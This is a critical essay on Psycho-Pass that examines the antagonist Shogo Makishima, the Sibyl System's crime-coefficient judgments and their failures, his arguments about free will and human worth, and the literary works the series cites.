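# Shogo Makishima and the case against machine judgment in Psycho-Pass

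## The Sibyl System and the man it cannot measure

Shogo Makishima is the antagonist of the first season of the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*. Fuji TV broadcast the season's 22 episodes between October 2012 and March 2013. Katsuyuki Motohiro and Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it at the studio Production I.G. Motohiro admired *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, which the screenwriter Gen Urobuchi had written, and in 2011 he proposed that they work together. Urobuchi created the story, planned the season and shared the scriptwriting mainly with the novelist Makoto Fukami. Urobuchi insisted on a dystopia in the manner of Philip K. Dick, whose story "The Minority Report" (1956) is about police who arrest people before they commit crimes.

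The series takes place in twenty-second-century Japan, a rich and peaceful country that has cut itself off from a world at war. A network called the Sibyl System scans the minds of its citizens, assigns them careers and decides whom the police may stun or kill. SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* sums up the result in the show's own utilitarian phrase, the greatest happiness for the greatest number. *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that Sibyl arose because people wanted stability, and that most of them willingly hand over their thinking to it.

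Akane Tsunemori, the heroine, joins the police in the first episode as an Inspector, an officer whose own scans are clear. Inspectors supervise Enforcers, who do much of the hunting and are themselves latent criminals, people Sibyl has marked as dangerous whether or not they have done anything. Shinya Kogami is an Enforcer who used to be an Inspector. His readings rose past the limit after a colleague was murdered and dismembered, a crime Makishima was behind.

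Makishima starts by helping other people kill, giving tools and advice to men and women with violent wishes and watching what they do. In episode 11 he kills Yuki Funahara in front of her friend Akane. He then hands out helmets that hide their wearers' minds from the scanners, and breaks into the tower that houses Sibyl while the police deal with the riots that follow. Akane arrests him there after he fights Kogami. Sibyl offers to spare his life if he joins it, but he refuses, escapes and prepares a biological attack on the country's grain. Kogami deserts the police to kill him. In the last episode Kogami stabs him, but Makishima gets away in a truck. Akane shoots out a tyre and he crashes in a field of oats, where, according to the fan-written Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Perfect World*, he kneels and waits. Kogami then shoots him in the head.

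### From the scan to the trigger

Sibyl's judgment of a person begins with what the show calls a cymatic scan. Scanners and drones across the city constantly read the bodies of passers-by and send the data to Sibyl, which uses it to work out each person's Psycho-Pass, a running record of their mental state. The Psycho-Pass includes the Hue, a colour that clouds as stress rises, and the Crime Coefficient, a number for how likely the person is to commit crimes. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, Sibyl calculates the Crime Coefficient from the stress level and other biological readings. Citizens whose Psycho-Pass worsens go to a clinic for care, and those who ignore the warnings and let it cloud further become latent criminals.

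The police enforce Sibyl's judgments with the Dominator, a gun that scans its target and that Sibyl sets according to the target's Crime Coefficient. Sanchez (2018) gives the thresholds in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*. At 99 or below, the trigger stays locked. From 100 to 299, the gun stuns, and the police take the person away for treatment. At 300 and above, it kills with a wave of energy that makes the body burst. Officers cannot fire a locked gun, but they may decline to fire an unlocked one, and Siddiqui finds "a sliver of autonomy" in that choice.

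The system turns states of the body into a numerical forecast, which the police treat as a verdict. Nobody in this sequence asks what the target has done. On her first day, Akane points her Dominator at Tomomi Masaoka, an elderly Enforcer who is explaining the job to her. His reading is over 120, and she is surprised by how normal he seems.

### The killing of Yuki Funahara

A person is criminally asymptomatic if their Crime Coefficient stays low even when they intend or commit crimes. The Japanese term, *menzai taishitsu*, means roughly "a constitution that absolves". Akane's readings also stay clear through the whole season, and reviewers at the time often paired her with Makishima for that reason, but her low readings alone do not make her criminally asymptomatic, because she commits no murders.

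The gap is widest in episode 11. A message in Yuki's name has drawn Akane and Kogami to a disused subway station. Kogami goes in alone, as The Fandom Post's *Psycho-Pass Episode #10* (2012) recounts, and finds that he and Yuki are the prey in a hunt Makishima has arranged for Toyohisa Senguji, a wealthy cyborg who kills people for sport. Kogami kills Senguji but is wounded several times. Makishima leads Yuki away, and Akane follows them alone.

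When Akane catches up with Makishima and aims her Dominator at him, it classifies him as "not a target for enforcement action" (Moe Sucks, *PSYCHO-PASS Ep. 11*, 2012). Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass* (2012) gives Senguji's reading as over 300 and Makishima's as 48, falling to zero as he gets closer to killing Yuki. A homeless man at whom Akane happens to point her gun in the first episode, while he is doing nothing in particular, reads 52.1, so by Sibyl's measure he is a greater danger to the public than Makishima holding a razor to a woman's throat.

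Makishima then gives Akane Senguji's old hunting shotgun, which she can fire without authorization, and tells her to shoot him if she wants to save her friend Yuki. She fires twice and misses, and Makishima cuts Yuki's throat. Accounts of the shooting differ, and whether she meant to hit him is open. Holcombe's *The Horror of Serenity* describes her as paralysed, and in the summary on TheTVDB, an episode database, she is unable to shoot. RandomC's detailed review of the episode, *「聖者の晩餐」 (Seija no Bansan)*, attributes her missing to the recoil, which catches her off guard. Lost in Anime's reviewer first wrote that she never pulled the trigger, then accepted readers' correction that she had fired twice, but took the misses to be deliberate. A RandomC reader noticed that she would not put down the Dominator and so had only one hand free for the shotgun, which helps to explain the misses.

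The detail matters for Makishima's argument because if Akane could not shoot at all, she would be a clear example of the dependence he complains about. In the series, she does disobey Sibyl, but badly and too late.

Makishima says the scanner detects nothing wrong because his mind and body register his crimes as sound, healthy acts. He adds that he kills by his own will and that Sibyl does not take will into account. He goes on to build a theory of human worth on this idea.

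The part about the body fits the way Sibyl calculates the number. If stress is an input, a man who stays calm while he kills will have the readings of a calm man. That would even explain the fall to zero. But calm can't be the whole explanation, because other killers in the series ought to benefit in the same way and don't. Senguji says he feels fully alive when he hunts, yet he is well over the lethal threshold. Rikako Oryo, a schoolgirl who turns her classmates' bodies into sculptures, works with an expression that Holcombe calls serene, yet Kogami's Dominator switches to its lethal setting as soon as he points it at her.

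Will is no better at explaining why the scanner fails on Makishima, and the series never gives a reason. A reader of Moe Sucks objected in the week of the broadcast that the brain presumably produces will too, so a good enough scanner could also measure it. Makishima has no reply to this, but he probably doesn't need one, since he only has to show that this scanner fails on him.

### Three ways for the number to be wrong

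In law, a criminal is someone who has done what the law forbids, but Sibyl classes anyone whose number is 100 or more as a criminal. The criminologist Mark A. Wood, in an article on the series that Siddiqui draws on, borrows the theorist John Cheney-Lippold's idea of a "measurable type", a category that consists of the pattern of data an institution uses to sort people into it. Siddiqui similarly argues that Sibyl judges a person's "datafied" self rather than the actual person.

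On that view, the Dominator makes no mistake when it locks in front of Makishima, because he is not a criminal by Sibyl's definition. The lock is a mistake only if the number is supposed to measure something beyond that definition, such as danger to other people. Everyone in the show assumes that it does, and they would hardly accept the gun otherwise. So it is fair to hold Sibyl to that standard, and the series shows it falling short in three different ways.

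Makishima is guilty, but Sibyl rates him as safe. One such case is enough to refute the claim that Sibyl is infallible, but not to show that it is inaccurate or that the country would be safer without it. A city that overlooks one killer among millions of people may still do better than any city with ordinary detectives. A reader of RandomC offered more or less this defence at the time, arguing that every society makes a couple of errors and that they are no reason to rebuild the system. The defence is sound about error rates, but it ignores how the police are equipped. Akane has one official weapon, and it locks when she aims it at the man she most needs to stop. Sibyl's designers have left no second check for the cases it gets wrong, so nothing limits the harm that even a very rare error can do.

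The opposite error is far more common in the series. In the first episode, a street scanner flags Nobuo Okura, who runs away, takes Chika Shimazu hostage and abuses her. Kogami kills him. By then Shimazu is so frightened that her own number has risen, and Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient* lists her readings as 110, then 162.9, then over 300. Kogami takes aim at her, but Akane stuns him. Shimazu begins to calm down once she sees that she will live, and her number drops back below the lethal line. Nobuchika Ginoza, the senior Inspector, then arrives and stuns her anyway.

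The episode shows that a few minutes of reassurance can bring someone's number down from "kill" to "stun." The number therefore measures a passing state, and death is an absurd response to a passing state. But the number may still have been accurate while it lasted, because terrified people do sometimes hurt others.

Shusei Kagari, another of Akane's Enforcers, is a harder case for Sibyl's defenders. A scan marked him as a latent criminal at the age of five, and he spent most of his youth in isolation. Nobody can find out whether the scan was right, because testing its forecast would have required letting him go free and seeing what he did. It seems bad enough that Sibyl confined a child and has no evidence that it read him correctly, even though his case doesn't prove that it misread him.

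The evidence can also be misleading, as Okura's case shows. He tells his hostage that he spent his life trying not to upset anyone, that one detector went off, and that since everyone now treats him as a criminal he may as well take what he wants. Siddiqui calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it would count as a successful prediction in any statistics that Sibyl kept.

The helmets are a separate problem from Makishima. In Prime Video's summary of episode 14, a man in a helmet walks into a pharmacy, kills the pharmacists and takes the medicines, and no alarm goes off because the scanner shows a clear Hue. The police wonder whether he is a second Makishima, but his helmet is copying the Psycho-Pass of somebody nearby. The scanner correctly reads a healthy mind but assigns the reading to the wrong person, so the helmet would work even against a scanner that measured minds perfectly.

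The helmets are therefore a weak argument against measuring people. They even partly support it, since nobody would bother to wear one unless their own reading were likely to give them away. They are a stronger argument against relying on the scanner alone, which may be enough for Makishima. According to SF Encyclopedia, he wants to discredit Sibyl by equipping people whose prospects it has ruined to evade it and kill, and he can do that whether the fault lies in the theory or in the equipment.

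### What Sibyl is made of

Late in the season, viewers learn that Sibyl, which the citizens believe is a computer, is a network of human brains from people who were criminally asymptomatic. Makishima finds out when Sibyl invites him to join. He declines, saying he would rather play the game than umpire it. When Akane finds out, Sibyl tells her that some of its members did worse things in their former lives than Makishima has done, that the good they have done since makes up for the harm, and that it needs his brain to develop further.

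So the instrument cannot measure the people who use it to judge everyone else. The second season builds its plot on this problem, as its villain, Kirito Kamui, demands that Sibyl submit to its own judgment and, with Akane's help, gets a Dominator pointed at it.

The revelation leads Sanchez to suspect that Sibyl fails to detect the intentions of asymptomatic people precisely because it finds them useful and so lets them pass. A scene in episode 16 supports this suspicion. When Kagari discovers the secret, Joshu Kasei, the chief of the Public Safety Bureau, aims a Dominator at him. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment*, the gun first goes into its stun setting, but she forces it into its most destructive one and kills him. Sibyl can evidently disregard the Crime Coefficient when it wants someone dead, yet it never does so to stop Makishima.

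Still, sparing Makishima is different from being unable to read him. The number on Akane's gun falls from 48 to zero while he acts, as if the gun were responding to something. If Sibyl only wanted to protect him, it could have shown her any harmless number and kept it there. The simpler explanation is that Sibyl cannot measure such people, knows that it can't, and collects them. Sanchez offers her idea only as something "one wonders", which is about as much confidence as it deserves.

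The brains also help answer a complaint about the writing. Reviewing the series for Kotaku in January 2013, Richard Eisenbeis objected that Makishima's immunity works like a deus ex machina, because the gun is made for shooting criminals and the chief criminal happens to be the exception. Only eleven episodes had aired, and the objection was reasonable at that point. The second half of the season answers most of it. Makishima's condition has a name, Sibyl has met it many times before, and the whole government consists of people who have it, so without them there would be no Sibyl for Makishima to fight. But Urobuchi never explains why this calm murderer reads zero and the calm schoolgirl does not, even though the plot depends on that difference.

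The revelation also changes the meaning of Ginoza's earlier visit to a counsellor in episode 13. The Fandom Post's *Psycho-Pass Episode #13 Anime Review* (2013) reports that his Crime Coefficient has risen seven points since the Makishima affair, to about 90, which is about ten points short of making him a latent criminal. RandomC's *「深淵からの招待」 (Shinen kara no Shoutai)* speculates that Sibyl has a built-in safeguard that raises the coefficient of anyone who starts to question it. Ordinary worry would have the same effect, since stress also raises the coefficient, so knowing about Makishima puts a police officer at risk under either explanation.

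In the same episode, Kasei gives the official position, insisting in RandomC's paraphrase that a system like this one works only if people have absolute trust that it is flawless. Kasei is an android through which Sibyl acts, though at that point she sounds like a senior official protecting her department. The brains that control her know Sibyl is flawed, because each of them once passed the scanners as Makishima does. Sibyl can keep the public's trust without being flawless as long as nobody hears about Makishima.

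## Free will, human worth and a life decided by a system

Makishima never gives his theory of human worth in one speech. It comes out in pieces over the season, as he talks to Akane, to the killers he sponsors and to his hacker, Gu-sung Choe. Put in order, the pieces make roughly this argument:

1. A life has worth only so far as the person acts from their own will. In episode 11, as Filippo Cervelli translates the speech in *Mindless happiness*, Makishima asks Akane whether people who live by Sibyl's oracle "without ever questioning their own will" have any value.

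2. People under Sibyl follow its verdicts without consulting their will. Makishima says he handed out the helmets to wake people whom Sibyl had made unable to recognise a danger in front of them. Santy and Soelistyo, in *The Panoptic Sibyl System and the Dystopia in Gen Urobuchi's Psycho Pass*, take the line from episode 20, while Hamrouni (2024), in *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism*, places it in episode 14.

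3. So their lives lack worth. Makishima calls such people livestock, both in the line about the helmets and in a closing monologue that Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho Pass Re Edit Episode 11* (2014) quotes from the re-edited version of the series.

4. Will shows itself only when someone has to decide without the system's cover. In episode 11 he tells Akane that she can never feel the weight of a decision while she remains Sibyl's puppet.

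5. So danger or impunity reveals what people are, and destroying Sibyl would give them back their worth. He tells Senguji in episode 11 that fear tests a man's soul, and Choe in episode 14 that the real test of people's worth is to give them power.

### What people hand over

Sibyl takes over much more than policing. Its aptitude test grades young people for particular kinds of work, and they choose among the jobs their grades allow. Santy and Soelistyo report that Akane has A grades for the Ministry of Economy and the Ministry of Technology, while her friend Yuki has a C for manual work. Hardly anyone is unemployed. When Akane learns in episode 4 that a murder victim had no job, she asks whether such people still exist. Cervelli adds that Sibyl coordinates love affairs and marriages and has abolished the universities.

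Citizens also let the system manage their moods. Because stress care is always available, few people ever have to work out for themselves what is troubling them.

Citizens also stop judging one another. In episode 14 Ginoza explains that nobody needs to be wary of strangers any more, because the scanners have already checked them. In the same episode a man in a helmet beats a woman to death in public while passers-by watch, and they later testify that they could not understand what was going on. This is Makishima's best evidence. The onlookers seem to have been waiting for an alarm before treating the attack as a crime. Some may simply have been afraid, and crowds have also stood by in cities without scanners, but fear would not make a beating hard to understand.

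### Eustress deficiency and the Oryo family

Makishima's other evidence is medical. In episode 7, he discusses eustress deficiency with Senguji. This illness, invented for the show, affects people who no longer have any eustress, the moderate stress that does people good. RandomC's *「紫蘭の花言葉」 (Shiran no Hanakotoba)* explains that the patient's response to stress wastes away from disuse, and the body sinks into a vegetative state. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Language of the Chinese Orchid*, people say that the illness causes most deaths that doctors record as heart failure of unknown cause, and life expectancy is falling despite better medicine. Makishima blames routine scanning, which he thinks has numbed people until some of them, whom he calls living corpses, cannot register a stimulus at all.

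His example is Roichi Oryo, a well-known illustrator who drew the dismembered bodies of girls. Oryo was a man of strict morals, and he meant the pictures to make viewers aware of their own cruelty. Then Sibyl began to measure everyone's mind, which seemed to finish his work. Holcombe adds that Oryo welcomed the change and stopped making art, but part of him remained uneasy, and he used more and more stress care to quiet it. He ends up in a hospital bed, where a nurse tells his daughter Rikako that he knows she is there and is happy to see her, but Rikako knows that he is aware of nothing.

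Oryo's decline supports Makishima less than it seems to. Nobody ordered Oryo to stop drawing. He had a goal, decided that someone else had reached it, retired, and took too much of a legal treatment. He lacked strain and purpose, but a person can lack both without having given up their will. A student who crams for the aptitude test complies fully with the system and still has plenty of stress. Lost in Anime's *Psycho Pass 07* (2012) connects stress and will by suggesting that the response to stress might itself be called the will to live. But any animal has a will to live, and Makishima is asking for more than that. Santy and Soelistyo even attribute the illness to too much pressure, since citizens must constantly worry about keeping their readings clear.

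The illness is good evidence that Sibyl's care harms people, and Hamrouni adds that Sibyl hides it. But the illness does little to show that the patients' lives are worthless, and few people who have sat with someone in hospital would agree that they are.

Rikako does draw something like that conclusion. She cannot forgive her father for abandoning his duty as an artist, so she takes it up herself, using real bodies. She kills only girls from her own boarding school, Oso Academy, which she accuses of turning its pupils into refined wives for men who want them as they would a classic piece of furniture. Choe, acting for Makishima, brings her the resin that preserves the corpses. In episode 6 she sympathises with a classmate, Yoshika Okubo, because Sibyl forces a kind of happiness on people who cannot choose the life they want. Okubo's stepfather has been harassing her, which has begun to cloud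 her Hue, so Sibyl is about to punish her for what someone else has done. Okubo needs rescuing from the system, but Makishima's pupil kills her and takes away whatever choices she had left.

Rikako ought to do well by Makishima's standard, since she acts on her own will against everything Sibyl teaches. But her sculptures copy her father's pictures, and Kogami finds the murders boring beside the earlier killings they imitate. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *And Then, Silence*, Makishima telephones her to say she has disappointed him, and Senguji hunts her down with robot dogs. She warns Senguji that Makishima will get bored and throw him away too. When Choe asks Makishima whether he hadn't really liked her, Makishima says he had, but he has found "a more interesting toy", meaning Kogami.

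### Midou, Senguji and the rioters

Masatake Midou, who came before Rikako, murdered popular online personalities and took over their avatars. Holcombe explains that Makishima wanted to see what Midou would do when he found out that a life spent copying others had left him with no identity of his own. Midou sobs, and Makishima mocks him and leaves him for the Enforcers to kill.

Makishima thinks more highly of Senguji. He secretly leaves Kogami the parts for a radio so that Kogami can call for help and get a Dominator. Senguji works out that Makishima has rigged the hunt against him and thanks him for it. Makishima promises to "witness the splendor of your life" until the last breath.

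Makishima consistently admires people who, when frightened, prove to be who they thought they were. Midou proves to have no self behind his roles, while Senguji remains a hunter. One could call this standard integrity, but it ignores whether what a person wills is worth doing. Makishima therefore rates Senguji, an old man who shoots people for sport, above everyone else in the first half of the season.

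With the helmets, Makishima extends the test to the public. He tells Choe that pushing people is not enough and that he wants to see what good citizens do when law and ethics no longer restrain them. Some of them rob and murder. In episode 15, a student kills two honour students and blames Sibyl, because its judgment means he will never have a decent job.

Makishima's experiment with the helmets is badly designed. Most of the people who put one on already have a use for it, so he learns nothing about those who might have used an hour of freedom to write a song or leave a husband. The riots also give him cover for the break-in at the tower, which suggests that he was not very interested in the results.

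The riots worked better as a lesson in independence, at least for a while. Angry Anime Bitches' *When it comes to our name we are famous* (2013) describes a whole population starting to question Sibyl's reliability. But the same review reports that the riots left many people in need of mental care, which Sibyl's clinics provide in this country.

### Akane's replies, and others

In episode 20, the best objections come up in conversations Akane imagines with people she has lost and with Makishima, just after Sibyl has shown her what it is made of. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Place Where Justice Is Found* lists Yuki and Kagari among the characters in the episode's flashbacks.

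She replies to Makishima that he judges a happiness he has never felt. He has stood outside the system all his life, so he is badly placed to say what a contented person inside it has or hasn't thought about. A Lost in Anime reader posting as Kenny made a related point while the series was airing. He wrote that people in the eleventh century lived without freedoms that viewers now take for granted, and must have had their own sense of happiness and freedom. He thought it was wrong to assume that Sibyl's citizens were waiting for a saviour.

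Makishima could answer that he never denied they were happy, and that Oryo's nurse thought Oryo was happy too. He cares about whether a life has worth, which he considers a separate question. That is a fair answer, but he still needs a reason to think that will is the *only* thing that gives a life worth, and he doesn't offer one. In episode 11 he puts the idea to Akane as a question and then behaves as though she had agreed. It is much easier to believe that acting from one's own will is one of several things that make a life good. That weaker claim would still count against Sibyl, but it would not excuse his treating Yuki as expendable.

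Akane's imagined talk with Yuki goes further. Yuki let the system guide her, but she could have looked for her own answer at any time. If the ability to question one's life is what matters, Yuki had it on the day she died. Makishima might reply that the ability withers when nobody uses it, and he could point to the passers-by in episode 14. He may well be right about them, but that is a reason to give people practice at deciding, and he ended Yuki's chance to practise when he cut her throat.

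The claim that people under Sibyl do not consult their will also fits some of the main characters badly. Akane had good offers from several ministries and chose the police because, as she tells an astonished Kagari in episode 2, she wanted to find out why she was born. So she did consult her will, within limits that Sibyl set. Kagari, whom Sibyl locked up as a child, never had an offer to accept without thinking.

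Makishima's best answer is that Akane is an exception and that Yuki, with her C, is closer to the rule. He can also say that Kagari's case is even worse than he claimed. Both replies are reasonable, but the second puts all the blame on Sibyl, and a prisoner does not lose his worth because someone has locked him in. Kagari makes about as free a decision as anyone in the series when Choe invites him to change sides in episode 16. He despises Sibyl and even asks Choe to destroy its core before he gets there, but he refuses to join because, as Psycho-Pass Wiki quotes him, his friends are upstairs fighting Choe's boss and he can't betray them.

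Kogami is another awkward case for Makishima because he uses Sibyl's gun without letting the system take responsibility for the killing. In episode 7, he tells Akane why he trains so hard with his bare hands: "the Dominator doesn't kill people. I do."

Makishima gives Akane a shotgun while he holds a razor to her friend's throat. He says that he is testing her will, but the test may measure her nerve instead. A soldier who had never questioned an order might have hit Makishima with the first shot, and a thoughtful person might have frozen.

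Makishima has a good reply to this. When Sibyl's verdict is right, the obedient person and the person who judges for herself do the same thing. An observer can tell them apart only when the verdict is wrong, so he needs a case where Sibyl fails, and his own immunity supplies one. The reasoning is sound, but such a test doesn't require a hostage. Akane had already faced a wrong verdict on her first day, when she stunned Kogami to save Shimazu. She faces another in episode 16, when she knocks Makishima out and arrests him even though Kogami tells her to kill him. On any sensible reading, these are acts of will. Yet Makishima has told her that only people who choose to become murderers of their own free will could judge him, which excludes anyone who freely decides against killing.

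The last objection is that Makishima has built a small Sibyl of his own. The critic Ryota Fujitsu, whom Cervelli cites, remarks that by instigating crimes Makishima tries to recreate the kind of control over individuals that he wants to destroy. He picks the subjects, sets the conditions, decides what counts as passing and gets rid of those who fail. He could answer that Sibyl forecasts what people will do, while he waits to see what they do. He could also say that he handed Akane a loaded gun and stood in front of it, a risk that no member of Sibyl takes. The difference between forecasting and waiting is real, and it is why he sometimes learns something about people that Sibyl missed, but he also arranges the situation so that only violence counts as an answer.

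Hamrouni reads Makishima more kindly and compares him to Raskolnikov, the student in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who believes that extraordinary men may kill for an idea that benefits humanity. On this reading, Makishima commits his crimes to restore the free will that Sibyl represses. But the extraordinary man has to decide on everyone else's behalf. Nobody in Japan asked Makishima to free them, and, like Sibyl, he acts without consulting them when he sets out to ruin the country's grain.

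### Why he turns Sibyl down

In episode 17, Makishima wakes up after his arrest and finds Kasei in the room. Her mechanical body currently houses the brain of Kozaburo Toma, the chief suspect in the murders in which Kogami lost his colleague. Toma explains that Sibyl has 247 members and that about 200 at a time are enough to judge the whole country. He admits that ruling the world gives him infinite pleasure. He also insists that members remain independent individuals, which Angry Anime Bitches' reviewer finds hard to believe.

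Makishima replies by citing *Gulliver's Travels*. In Jonathan Swift's satire, a doctor proposes to end political quarrels by cutting opposing politicians' brains in half and swapping the halves, so that the two halves can settle the matter inside one skull. Makishima sees Sibyl as the same operation on a larger scale. He then tears the android body apart, escapes from the transport plane and, as Lost in Anime notes, has the courtesy to telephone Kogami afterwards.

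Makishima says he refuses Toma's offer because he would rather play than referee. This fits his theory, since a referee decides other people's games and risks nothing, but it fits his own conduct less well. For the first ten episodes he does little except set up other people's contests and watch them, and Holcombe singles out the confrontation with Akane as the moment when he finally makes himself vulnerable. Perhaps the offer repels him partly because he has already been acting as a referee.

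Human minds do the judging in Sibyl, and Kasei says that without them it could monitor little more than vague stress levels. This discovery would answer an objection to machines judging people, but Makishima's complaint is mainly about the people who receive the verdicts. They put their own judgment aside, whether the verdict comes from a processor or from a vault full of brains.

The discovery gives Makishima another argument. In episode 20, Sibyl tells Akane that in a truly completed system nobody questions the operator's will. So citizens neglect their own will and may not ask about the will of those who rule them. This ordinary complaint about unaccountable government needs no theory of human worth, and Akane can share it without regarding anyone as livestock. She acts on it when she agrees to help Sibyl capture Makishima only if it guarantees Kogami's life, according to Angry Anime Bitches'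 *Psycho-Pass Episode 20* (2013).

### Alone and replaceable

Makishima's complaint changes tone near the end. In episode 21 he says that when the system watches over everyone, a circle of people is worthless, and that each person sits in a small cell, tamed by a private peace of mind. He also says late in the season that everyone is alone and anyone can be replaced. The aptitude test partly supports him, because if Sibyl assigns people to jobs by their grades, anyone else with the same grades will fit just as well.

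Makishima's own conduct weakens his argument, however, and so does Kagari's. Makishima could use Yuki as a hostage only because Akane could not replace her. Kagari would not trade his friends for a chance to bring down the system he hated. Makishima treats people as replaceable more plainly than anyone else in the series, and had picked out Kogami as Rikako's replacement by the time she was dead.

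Kogami's explanation for Makishima's loneliness comes largely from Joji Saiga, a former professor who withdrew to the mountains when Sibyl closed the universities. Makishima has been an outsider since childhood. Kogami remarks that in a country that runs on Sibyl's readings, people hardly count someone as human if Sibyl does not recognise him. A Psycho-Pass that never clouds, which most citizens would envy, may have meant to Makishima that the system everyone trusted registered nothing when it scanned him. Cervelli thinks this lack of kinship may have provoked his wish to kill.

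Makishima's loneliness doesn't refute his argument, but it makes his use of the word "livestock" harder to excuse. He knew what it was like to live among people who hardly saw him as human, yet he came to regard most of them the same way.

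## The books Makishima quotes and what he uses them for

Makishima talks about books with almost everyone he works with, and the rest of the cast discusses them too. Hamrouni counts around fifty works that the series mentions or discusses, and SF Encyclopedia finds the show "perhaps overeager to prove its intellectual credentials". Critics also add comparisons of their own, so Makishima often gets credit for references that other characters or critics made. *The Literary Secrets of Psycho-Pass* (Ekens, 2015) begins with Makishima's love of literature, but the works that follow include a novel that Kogami reads and a short story that nobody in the series seems to mention. The table sorts the main references by who makes them.

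| Work or author | Who brings it in | Where |
|---|---|---|
| George Orwell, William Gibson, Philip K. Dick | Makishima, talking to Choe | Episode 15 |
| Marcel Proust's madeleine | Makishima, who dips one in his tea | Episode 15 |
| William Shakespeare, *Titus Andronicus* | Rikako Oryo, then Makishima | Episodes 6 and 8 |
| Søren Kierkegaard | Rikako Oryo | Episode 7 |
| Joseph Conrad, *Heart of Darkness* | Kogami, who reads it | Episode 13 |
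| Max Weber | Joji Saiga | Episode 19 |
| Michel Foucault, Jeremy Bentham | Kogami, guessing what Makishima would cite | Episode 19 |
| Proust, *Swann's Way* | Kogami, who has a copy | Episode 22 |
| Conrad's Kurtz as a parallel to Makishima | Ekens | Critics only |
| Richard Connell, "The Most Dangerous Game", as the model for Senguji | Ekens | Critics only |
| Fyodor Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov | Hamrouni | Critics only |

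Friedrich Nietzsche is harder to connect with one character. RandomC finds Nietzsche's *Beyond Good and Evil* in episode 13 and applies its warning about fighting monsters to the Inspectors, who hunt killers and risk becoming like them. Ekens connects Nietzsche with Makishima, because Makishima thinks that Sibyl holds back exceptional people and that the strong may do as they like with the weak. That view fits his treatment of Rikako and Yuki well enough, but it fits poorly with the helmets, which gave power to ordinary citizens.

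### Orwell, Gibson or Dick

In episode 15, Makishima and Choe compare their society with the futures novelists have imagined. RandomC's *「硫黄降る街」 (Iou Furu Machi)* reports that Makishima prefers Philip K. Dick to George Orwell and William Gibson. Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) popularised the kind of science fiction that hacker characters like Choe come from. Makishima urges Choe to read Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and, according to the blog Otaku Journalist, sees their town as a parody of it.

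Makishima carries a copy of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which would have been the obvious book to use against Sibyl. In that novel the Party watches its members through telescreens, rewrites the past and tortures dissidents. O'Brien, a Party officer, tells his prisoner Winston Smith that the Party wants power for its own sake. In a speech that Hamrouni quotes, O'Brien adds that the Party is building the exact opposite of the "stupid hedonistic Utopias" of earlier reformers. Sibyl's Japan is much closer to the utopias O'Brien despises. Motohiro described it as a mixture of Google and Disneyland, and most people who live there are happy with it.

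Still, the two governments have a good deal in common. Ekens points out that citizens of both behave as if someone might check on them at any moment, and that hardly anyone under Sibyl except old Masaoka has learned any history. Sibyl also lies about what it is made of and uses terror. Sanchez argues that the Dominator's spectacular killings frighten everyone else into line. Toma, who takes infinite pleasure in ruling, resembles O'Brien.

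Orwell's Party terrorises its own members and mostly leaves the poor majority alone, whereas Sibyl comforts the majority and uses violence only on the people it has marked. Makishima blames citizens for giving up their will, and he could hardly blame people the police had tortured into obedience. He needs a dystopia that people have more or less agreed to, so he has a reason beyond taste to prefer Dick.

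"The Minority Report", the Dick story that critics usually mention, resembles Sibyl less than its reputation suggests. Its police depend on three people who foresee murders, including the killer and victim in each, so a forecast can turn out to be false. A Crime Coefficient doesn't predict a particular act, so no event could show that a reading of 150 was wrong.

The closer likeness is in how officials protect each system's reputation. Dick's police chief, John Anderton, learns of a forecast that he will commit murder. He could prove it wrong by refusing to kill, but he commits the murder so that the public will keep trusting the forecasts. Kasei reasons similarly when she warns Ginoza that officers who doubt the Dominator could lead every citizen to doubt the social order.

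Sanchez argues that *Psycho-Pass* differs from Orwell and Dick because they treat individual freedom as the highest good, while the series weighs it against general happiness. She is right about Orwell, but Dick's Anderton weighs freedom in a similar way when he sacrifices his own to save the police system.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) suits Makishima better. Its hero hunts androids that pass for human. He identifies them with a test that measures involuntary bodily reactions to questions, many about cruelty to animals, and he kills those that fail. His colleagues worry that the test might also condemn some humans with blunted emotions. At home, people set their moods with a machine. The novel therefore contains early versions of both the Dominator and Sibyl's stress care. Otaku Journalist connects the novel's question about what makes someone human with Makishima's failure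 to register as a normal person. "Parody" is a fair word for the parallel because it is reversed: the androids fail their test for lack of empathy, while Makishima, who has very little, gets a perfect score.

In the same conversation he says he prefers paper books to electronic ones and, as Lost in Anime quotes him, that "reading is a form of meditation". This sounds like a protest against a society run by machines, but it also means he uses books to look after his state of mind, much as his neighbours use the clinic.

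### Tea, Shakespeare and a parable

In *Swann's Way*, the first volume of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, the narrator tastes a madeleine dipped in tea, and his childhood comes back to him without effort. Makishima dips his own madeleine and speaks fondly of a world where "everyday things are done in an everyday way". Hamrouni thinks he is remembering life before Sibyl. But RandomC infers from Masaoka's account in episode 13 that the Dominators, at least, have existed for more than thirty or forty years, and Makishima looks younger than that. If so, he is probably nostalgic for a world he knows only from books.

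Rikako brings *Titus Andronicus* into the series, in episode 6 according to the fan-edited site TV Tropes. In Shakespeare's play, two men rape Lavinia and cut off her hands and tongue so that she cannot accuse them. She writes their names in the sand with a stick, and her father later kills her to end her shame. Ekens thinks Rikako finds Lavinia's defiance empowering. Holcombe suggests that Rikako saw her classmate Okubo as another Lavinia, whom society would destroy for being a victim.

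Makishima quotes *Titus Andronicus* over Rikako's death in episode 8. Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass 08* (2012) connects the quotation with Tamora, who takes revenge on Titus for the ritual killing of her son, and raises the possibility that Makishima has a private grudge too. The season never gives him one, and the quotation adds nothing to his case against Sibyl. He has just handed a schoolgirl over to a man who hunts people, and quoting Shakespeare makes this seem grander than it is. Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked* criticizes him for twisting famous texts for his own uses, which is fair here.

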